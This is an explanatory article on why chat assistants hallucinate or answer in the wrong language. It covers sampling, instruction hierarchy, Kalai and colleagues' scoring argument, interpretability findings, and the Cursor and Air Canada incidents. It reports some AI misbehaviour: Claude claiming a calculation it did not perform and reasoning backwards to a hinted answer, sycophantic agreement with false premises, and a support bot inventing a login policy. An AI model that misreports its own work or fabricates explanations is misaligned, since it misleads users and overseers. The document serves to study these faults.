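# Hallucinated and wrong-language answers in chat assistants, and system-prompt guardrails against them

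## How a chat assistant is put together and what counts as a failure

A chat assistant is a product in which people talk with a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Many shops, banks and public offices also run their own assistants, usually on a model they rent from one of a few developers. The operator is whoever runs the product and decides how it should behave. OpenAI is both the operator of ChatGPT and the developer of its model, while a shop is usually only the operator of its assistant.

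Two of the faults that users meet in chat assistants are hallucinations and wrong-language responses. A hallucination is content stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the model's knowledge or the material supplied to it. A wrong-language response is an answer wholly or partly in a language the user neither asked for nor would expect. Operators often address both by adding a guardrail instruction, such as "say so if you do not know", to the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation. Such an instruction can affect only some of the parts of an assistant where these faults begin, so this section first describes those parts briefly.

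### From a message to an answer

If a customer asks a garden centre's assistant when the shop opens on Sunday, software puts the question into a longer text and sends all of it to the model. The text begins with the system prompt, in which the operator sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces one from the company's own Claude apps. Its several thousand words cover tone, refusals and formatting, among other topics, and it has a slot where the software fills in the current date, since the model has no clock.

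The earlier messages of the conversation follow, then the new one. If the operator has added retrieval, the software also fetches documents, here perhaps the garden centre's web pages, and adds them to the input for the model to answer from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats the input as a list of messages, each with a role that shows where it came from: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The software then converts the list into tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one. The input can hold only a limited number of tokens. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the limit, the software drops part of the history and gives priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what was dropped.

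Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the next steps in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. The model turns the input into a score for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token. The servers append that token to the input and run the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends its turn or the answer reaches a length limit. Some models generate hidden reasoning in the same way before the visible answer.

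Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of only twenty tokens, so nobody can check every possible answer in advance. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlucky choice can redirect the rest of the answer.

Anything the operator puts in the input, such as a rule or a web page, works by shifting these probabilities. For example, a retrieved page with the line "Sunday 10–4" makes "ten" far more likely to follow "we open at", but other words remain possible.

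### Choosing one token out of five

Take a vocabulary of just five tokens, with made-up numbers. The answer so far reads "On Sunday we open at", and the candidates are four English words and one French one, "neuf" (nine). The middle column of the table gives the model's own probabilities. The outer columns show the effect of temperature, a number $T$ that divides every score $z_i$ before the scores become probabilities:

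$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 73.1% | 50% | 35.0% |
| ten | 18.3% | 25% | 24.8% |
| eight | 6.6% | 15% | 19.2% |
| noon | 1.9% | 8% | 14.0% |
| neuf | 0.1% | 2% | 7.0% |

Raising the temperature $T$ spreads probability more evenly across the possible tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

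Most products also cut off the unlikely end of the list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 3, the draw is between "nine", "ten" and "eight", whatever the temperature. Top-p sampling keeps tokens from the top of the list until their total probability reaches a threshold p. At T = 1 the first three tokens total 90 percent, so with p = 0.95 "noon" is also kept and "neuf" is excluded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the prompt "2 + 2 =" to illustrate why many developers prefer top-p. Top-k with k = 50 keeps 49 wrong answers, while top-p keeps only "4".

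Common serving software applies top-p after temperature, as *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) notes, so the pool of candidate words grows as the temperature rises. At T = 2 the four English words total only 93 percent, and "neuf" can be drawn again. The top-p threshold matters as much as the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical for Claude. At 0.99, "neuf" would stay in the pool even at T = 1.

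None of these rules checks whether an answer is true. If the garden centre in fact opens at ten, every cut described above still leaves "nine" as the most likely answer, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the frequency of that wrong answer from 50 percent to 73. Sampling settings can remove a stray foreign word, but they cannot correct a model that ranks a wrong answer first. Some operators also cannot choose these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who reach the model through that reseller, warns that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

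### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the input and on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that developers adjust in training and that stay fixed while the assistant answers. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which gives it much of what it can later recall about the world. At this point the model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tunes its models on text laid out as conversations in which the model is only one of the participants. Some post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader rates them, and training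 makes the highly rated kind more likely.

Post-training also teaches the model whose instructions take precedence. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's ranking, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI reserves the system role for itself, so a garden centre that builds on an OpenAI model sends its system prompt (the operator's text, in ordinary usage) as a developer message. That message still outranks the customer's. Text from a tool, which commonly includes retrieved pages, has no authority of its own, and the model should treat any commands in it as information. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

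Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with every possible answer, then goes through the roles from the top down, keeping only the answers that each role's instructions allow. It skips any instruction that would leave no answer. If the operator forbids the assistant to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the procedure skips the user's request. If the user asks for a reply in two sentences, that doesn't conflict with the operator's rule, so the assistant should comply.

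Researchers have measured how closely models keep to this. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 83 percent on a test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, and 95 percent after Guo and colleagues trained it further on such conflicts. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, the same training raised its score from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. These tests provoke conflict on purpose, and an ordinary customer asking about compost will cause far fewer lapses. But an operator who writes a rule into the system prompt should expect the model to follow it only most of the time, which is a weaker guarantee than program code gives.

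### What counts as a failure

An answer is a failure if it departs from what the operator intended or from what the user could reasonably expect. Without some such standard, calling an answer faulty would mean only that someone disliked it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this case for publishing the company's own standard: once the intended behaviour is public, outsiders can judge whether a surprising answer is a mistake or deliberate. A garden centre is unlikely to publish anything comparable, so anyone judging its assistant has to infer the centre's intentions from the system prompt and the evident purpose of the product.

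An outdated answer is not always a failure. The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. When asked who holds an office, the model is supposed to give its latest information, note that this may be out of date, and point to web search. Suppose the office changed hands in September and a user asks in December. An answer that names the predecessor with that warning does what Anthropic intended and gives the user fair notice. Without the warning, the same answer fails on both counts. The warning hardly excuses naming the predecessor after a web search, because a user who has watched the assistant search can reasonably expect the current holder.

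Wrong-language answers are harder to judge, because a message doesn't always show which language the user expects. If someone writes a question in Spanish and pastes in an English error message, the question shows that they want to read Spanish, so an English answer is a failure. But if someone switches between Spanish and English mid-sentence, the operator has set no language, and the earlier conversation gives no hint, an English answer doesn't go against anything that anyone intended or could count on. The *Model Spec*'s general rule for unclear intent suits this case: the assistant should use the context, make a safe guess where possible, and state the assumption or ask. A test that counts every language mismatch between a message and its reply will overcount failures, because it includes these acceptable answers.

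Some refusals are what the operator wanted. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for the latest sports news, and the assistant steers the user back to cooking. The developer's instruction doesn't explicitly forbid sport, but OpenAI marks the refusal as correct because an off-topic answer would violate the spirit of the instruction. The user may be annoyed but can't reasonably expect football scores from a recipe app, so the assistant hasn't failed on either count. If it had refused to say how long to cook chicken, it would have failed on both. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how often an assistant fails.

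### Where a failure starts

Errors in different layers of the assistant can look the same to the user. Suppose the garden centre's assistant gives the opening time as nine when it is ten. The error may come from the weights, because old web pages in the pretraining text listed nine and nothing in the input corrected them. Retrieval may have fetched last year's page, which the model repeated accurately. The operator may have typed the wrong hour into the system prompt. Or the serving software, which assembles the input and runs the model, may have trimmed an overlong page and lost the line with the Sunday hours.

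These faults need different repairs. Correcting the web page fixes the second but not the third. Retraining the model might fix the first, but a shop usually cannot retrain a model it rents. It can instead put the right hours into the input, through retrieval or the system prompt. A guardrail instruction to be accurate does not supply the opening hours. At best, it might lead the model to express doubt when the error comes from its weights. If the retrieved page is out of date, the instruction gives the model no way to detect that.

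Wrong-language responses can be grouped by cause in the same way. The cause may be a tendency learned in training, a retrieved page in another language, the wording of the system prompt, or a server fault. In 2025, Anthropic found that a server misconfiguration had put Thai and Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and fixed the problem by undoing the configuration change.

Even a developer with full control of the weights cannot train away every fault. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from its published intentions. Training can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour, and it never covers every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

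To find which layer caused a bad answer, an operator can save the exact input and run it again several times, then change one part at a time: remove the retrieved page, correct the prompt, or restore the text that the software cut. If the wrong answer disappears when the page is removed, the page caused it. If it comes and goes while the input stays the same, the likely cause is sampling or the servers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draw, can remove variation from sampling but not from a rented model's servers. Hydari and Iqbal note that the mix of requests a server processes together, and small differences in its arithmetic, can alter the probabilities before any token is drawn, and the operator usually can't see either. An intermittent fault of that kind may stay unexplained until the company that runs the servers investigates.

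## What hallucination is and why training produces it

A statement is a hallucination if it is false, or if nothing the model learned in training or was given as input supports it. Suppose the garden centre's assistant has no page with the Sunday hours and answers "ten". Even if the shop does open at ten, the answer is a hallucination, because it was a guess. Some definitions leave such cases out. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture at MIT, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. Most of the experiments below use this simpler definition, because a grader then needs only the right answer and doesn't have to judge what the model had learned.

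When a model answers a question without knowing the answer, its response often changes from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this narrower case of hallucination confabulation. For example, a customer might ask three times what year the shop opened and get three different years.

### Faults that look like hallucination

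The definition is based on what an answer says, and faults with other causes can also produce false statements. An outdated answer repeats something that used to be true, so it has a real source that could be found in old enough pages. A reasoning error starts from correct facts but reaches a wrong conclusion, as when the assistant has the right price and the right number of bags but miscalculates the total.

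A model can tell a deliberate falsehood only if the right answer is available to it. For example, if the system prompt tells the assistant to call a plant sold out while the stock list in the same input shows twelve, the assistant is following an instruction when it gives the false reply. A model that hallucinates usually doesn't have the right answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case somewhere in between. Researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute. Claude gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of that calculation inside the model.

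Assistants sometimes agree with a mistake in the user's message, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a customer writes "since you're closed on Mondays", and the assistant agrees even though the page in its input lists Monday hours. If the assistant answers correctly when the customer asks again without the premise, the premise caused the error. Similarly, when the cosine test included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer.

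### Contradicting the input or inventing facts

Researchers often divide hallucinations by what they contradict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example of each type. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, though there is only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training text or the outside world. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

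Anyone can catch an answer that contradicts the input by comparing the two, but catching an invention takes outside knowledge, which a customer who had to ask probably lacks. The remedies differ too. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but as Kalai and colleagues note, it may not fix a miscount. An invented refund policy, a well-known fault in customer service, can belong to either group, depending on whether the real policy was in the input.

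The line between hallucinations and reasoning errors is blurred. Counting the letters in a word like "DEEPSEEK" looks like a reasoning task, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, gets it right by spelling the word letter by letter. But the difficulty comes partly from the input format, because the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters.

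### How pretraining produces errors

Falsehoods in the training text contribute to hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, would make things up even if every sentence it learned from were true. They reason that to write only valid text, a model must in effect be able to tell valid text from invalid, so whatever makes the two hard to tell apart will also cause errors in what the model writes.

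To make this exact, they split all plausible texts into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$, and imagine a test. Half of its items come from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The test-taker has to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the test-taker: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. They then prove that

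$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it mislabels. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. If it were large, the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down, so further training would reduce the difference.

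The factor of two comes from the two ways to mislabel a text. If the model gives a false text a probability above $1/|E|$, it writes that text at least that often, while the text's weight in the test is only half of $1/|E|$. If the model gives a true text too little probability, the missing probability must go to other texts. A small $\delta$ keeps it from going to texts above the threshold, and the few valid texts below the threshold cannot hold much, so most of it goes to false texts.

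One example of the formula is a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. If we ignore "I don't know" as an answer, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. With no information about the birthday, a base model spreads its probability evenly and gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold. It therefore labels every date invalid, which is wrong for the half of the test items that are true, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate when it guesses evenly is 364/365, which is also about 99.7 percent.

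A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can't learn arbitrary facts this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photos. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photo.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a base model will face a question like that, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing for gauging how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a sample appeared exactly once, roughly a fifth of future draws will be items the sample didn't contain.

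Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20 percent of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. The model can only guess at these, so it should get at least about 20 percent of the questions wrong, mainly those about the missing birthdays. It may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, since their count is used only to estimate how many are missing.

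"About" stands for some corrections. The full theorem subtracts $2/364$, the gap $\delta$, and a term that shrinks as the number of statements $N$ grows:

$$\frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 million statements, this term and the $2/364$ together come to two percentage points, leaving a floor of 18 percent minus $\delta$. With 10,000 statements, the term alone is about 0.9, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can get close to the floor, so in their setting the share of facts seen once is a fair prediction of the error rate as well as a minimum.

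The theorem about one-off facts assumes an idealised setting in which each fact is random, can be written only one way, and is asked about as often as it appears in the training text. Customers don't ask about facts in those proportions. The prediction still fits some cases, such as national capitals, which models rarely get wrong because nearly all of them appear many times in the training text. It fits references to books and papers less well. Publications are mentioned repeatedly, so few should be one-offs, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem.

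Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text would not remove the floor, because the theorem already allows for them. A base model learns how often people write such answers after a given question, but the questions people can't answer may not be the ones the model would get wrong.

### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Developers can reward "I don't know" in post-training, so the base model's errors don't have to persist. Many still do, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing an unknown birthday gives a model a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and abstaining gives it no chance. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and lose none for its roughly 3,640 false answers.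 However unsure a model is, abstaining never gives it a higher expected score than guessing under this rule.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model marks each reply out of ten. Under its marking instructions, an honest "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, and a passable answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

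Tests of two small OpenAI models show what such scoring hides. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question alone, then again with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should therefore make its best guess.

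| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contained only the question, the older o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it answered almost everything. Its share of right answers rose by about six percentage points, and its share of wrong answers rose by 56. So most of its abstentions were sound, and perhaps one in ten was needless because the model would have answered correctly.

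These figures show what the scoreboards reward, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from them, and OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scoreboards influence a model through the people who choose its training data and decide which version to release, and neither version of the paper measures those choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on this test than the company's older model, which is some evidence that developers can resist pressure from the scoreboards.

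### A scoring rule that makes abstaining pay

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the question states. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

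The right-hand side is positive when $p$ is greater than $t$ and negative when it is smaller, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80 percent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60 percent sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

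| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the penalty be stated in the questions themselves, in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing between a bold answer and a careful one.

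The *Nature* version keeps the main theorems and the rule but corrects one error. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a wrong answer at $t = 0.75$ as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67 percent confidence upwards. The journal version gives 3, which follows from the formula. It also adds newer examples of hallucination. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong meaning for the letters PGGB.

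The larger addition is an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tried a simple precaution: the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary marking, with no rule stated, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer watching that number would drop it. With a cost of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised the same model's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Once the questions stated the marking rule, double-checking improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

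Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the scoring terms. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but not nearly enough. This suggests that a model can respond to a stated threshold and still be far too confident. Plainer instructions to admit ignorance have been tested separately.

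### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

The statistical argument leaves out the model's internal workings. Anthropic's researchers studied these in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by tracing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to some concept. They asked about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. Without the chat format, Haiku behaved like a base model and continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him.

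As far as the researchers could trace, post-training had added a default reluctance to answer. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active for almost any question in the chat format. If the question concerns somebody familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model answers. To test this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, and Anthropic reports that Claude then claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

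The same error can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active and suppressed the features that would have produced a refusal. When the researchers weakened the "known entity" features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this change when asked about a less familiar researcher. The mechanism seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, even when the model lacks the particular fact.

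The method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity. One intervention, switching on the "unknown name" features, failed to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. But the basic pattern also appears outside Claude. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found corresponding features in a small Google model and tested them by intervention.

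Not every model has an effective brake of this sort. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares how several models respond to questions about people of varying fame. Some often answered "unknown", while others produced a confident-looking biography every time.

### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

If a model's internal state differed whenever it made something up, developers could train it to abstain on that signal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a clear signal for some hallucinations and hardly any for others. They gave two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago", which is wrong but reflects a strong association, because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The model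 has no such association for an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, so an answer like "Portland" has no particular basis.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the place where the model picks the next word, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the name if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

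Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct recall. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because of how they did the sorting. But the resemblance held when they corrupted the model's internal representation of the name, which had played no part in the sorting. Existing detectors try to spot hallucinations from signals such as these. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.86 to 0.93 on LLaMA's unassociated errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on its associated errors.

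Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions it got wrong and still answer the ones it got right. It learned to refuse 82 percent of the questions with unassociated errors but only 33 percent of those with associated errors. This fits the Karpathy case, where a familiar name was enough for the model to give a wrong answer.

How much this matters in a product depends on what people ask. Associated errors made up 1 percent of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent of those about the most popular, judged by Wikipedia page views. Cheang and colleagues infer that such errors may be a substantial part of what users encounter, since people tend to ask about well-known things. But even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common, at 34 percent. A larger model with some information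 about nearly everyone might show a different balance, but the study didn't include one.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Several authors have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats answering as an auction in which parts of the model, each with some of the knowledge, compete to shape the reply. Ideally, the reply would report that knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than the parts supplied, draw on every relevant part, and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can meet all four demands at once when the parts compete over a fact they share.

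The paper's example shows that its result is less alarming than its title suggests. A model has learned that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. When a user asks for the outcome, the model could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15 percent. It could reply only that it has no information about the outcome, which leaves out what it has learned, or that it has no information about the talks at all, which is untrue. Or it could describe the talks and say that it has no information about how they ended. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last reply more irritating than a confident invention, but a garden centre can accept that drawback.

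Karpowicz's theorem defines hallucination as more confidence than the model's parts justify, so even a true answer can involve hallucination. Karpowicz also says the result does not mean that every model or every query must produce hallucinations. As Karpowicz summarises two other proofs, Xu and colleagues show that no language model can learn every computable function, so each must get some answers wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues show that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. Both results can be true, since a model may be certain to fail on some questions and still fail very rarely.

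Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Their program answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. It has a large $\delta$ in their formula because it isn't built to match the training text. Only base models have to match that text, so Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for them.

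That settles the question of principle, but the program would not be a useful assistant. A useful assistant has to handle an endless variety of questions and judge each time whether its answer is good enough to give. The four models that scored below zero judged badly even when they were told the penalty, and associated errors produce little internal sign that anything is wrong. Any assistant can avoid more errors by abstaining more often, but it will then also withhold some correct answers.

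Training can change how readily a model declines to answer instead of guessing. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several methods of fine-tuning on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them about concepts the testers had made up. Models trained with one method, Recall Rewrite, identified far more of the unanswerable questions than models trained with the others. They also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so some of the method's success may come from general caution rather than a better sense of what the model knows.

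## How hallucinations arise in a running product

Training explains why a model tends to guess when it lacks an answer. Whether it has the answer often depends on the product, because much of what customers ask about, such as the garden centre's returns policy or the status of an order, exists only in the operator's records. The product also introduces new facts that the model can get wrong, such as whether it has just cancelled an order.

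### A role without the policy

Operators usually begin a system prompt with a role, such as "You are the support agent for our garden centre. Answer questions about orders and returns." If the prompt stops there, the model has none of the shop's rules. The role still makes the model likely to start an answer with words like "our policy is", and it then has to finish the sentence, probably with a rule that many other shops have. Because the model is writing as the shop's agent, the customer reads this guess as a statement by the company.

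The support bot for Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, may have failed in this way in April 2025. Cursor had started logging users out when they moved between computers, and some asked support why. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes the bot's emailed reply, signed "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The bot told several customers about the rule, according to a *New York Times* article collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

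Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy, and apologised. He attributed the episode to a hallucination and a bug in how Cursor managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. By then the story had spread among developers, and some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

The bot may have adapted its rule of one device per subscription from a similar statement. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply written in the company's voice agreed that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time" and blamed the logouts on side effects of recent changes. That limit is looser, since a customer could still alternate between two computers, but a bot that had retrieved a statement like it could have turned it into the stricter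 rule. Another user traced the fault to version 0.48.9 and possibly 0.48.8, in which a single login opened more than ten sessions and made the earlier ones expire.

The login software caused the logouts, and the support bot gave a false reason for them. The bot probably had no information about the bug, and a customer who asks why prompts it to give an explanation. But nobody outside Anysphere can rule out a retrieval error without the bot's saved input.

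### When retrieval finds the wrong page

Retrieval software commonly ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question and adds the top few to the model's input. Some document always ranks first, even if none contains the answer. Suppose a customer asks whether the garden centre will refund a tree that died over the winter, and the closest match is a page about returning unopened goods within 30 days. With that page in its input, the model is likely to answer "within 30 days", which appears on the page but doesn't apply to dead trees.

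If the search returns nothing, the software may send the model only the question, and the model again guesses from what it learned about other shops. These guesses are often right, because shops' policies resemble each other. An operator who tries ten questions before launch may therefore see ten good answers and conclude that retrieval works.

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's false policy may be an example of this, or it may not involve a language model at all. The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares and that customers who had "already travelled" could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's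 issue date by filling in a refund form.

Air Canada offered reduced fares, but not to people who applied after their trip. The chatbot's reply linked to the page where the airline excluded such claims. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied six days after the first purchase, and was still exchanging emails with the airline the following February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

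Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another, so the link to the correct page did not help the airline. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

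Which layer failed is unknown because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If an employee wrote the reply as a fixed script, the fault was an ordinary editing mistake. If a language model wrote it with the linked page in its input, the model contradicted its source. If the model did not have the page, it made up the missing information. The evidence doesn't establish that the reply was an AI hallucination, though people still cite the case as a typical one, as a security executive did to Goldman after the Cursor affair.

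### Questions that assume something false

A customer may ask, "Does the spring discount cover roses?" when the garden centre has no spring discount. If none of the shop's pages mentions discounts, nothing in the input contradicts the customer. Either "yes" or "no" would imply that the discount exists. To answer correctly, the model has to infer from the lack of any mention that there is no discount, or at least notice that it has no evidence of one. This is harder than correcting a customer who has the opening hours wrong, because the pages list the correct hours.

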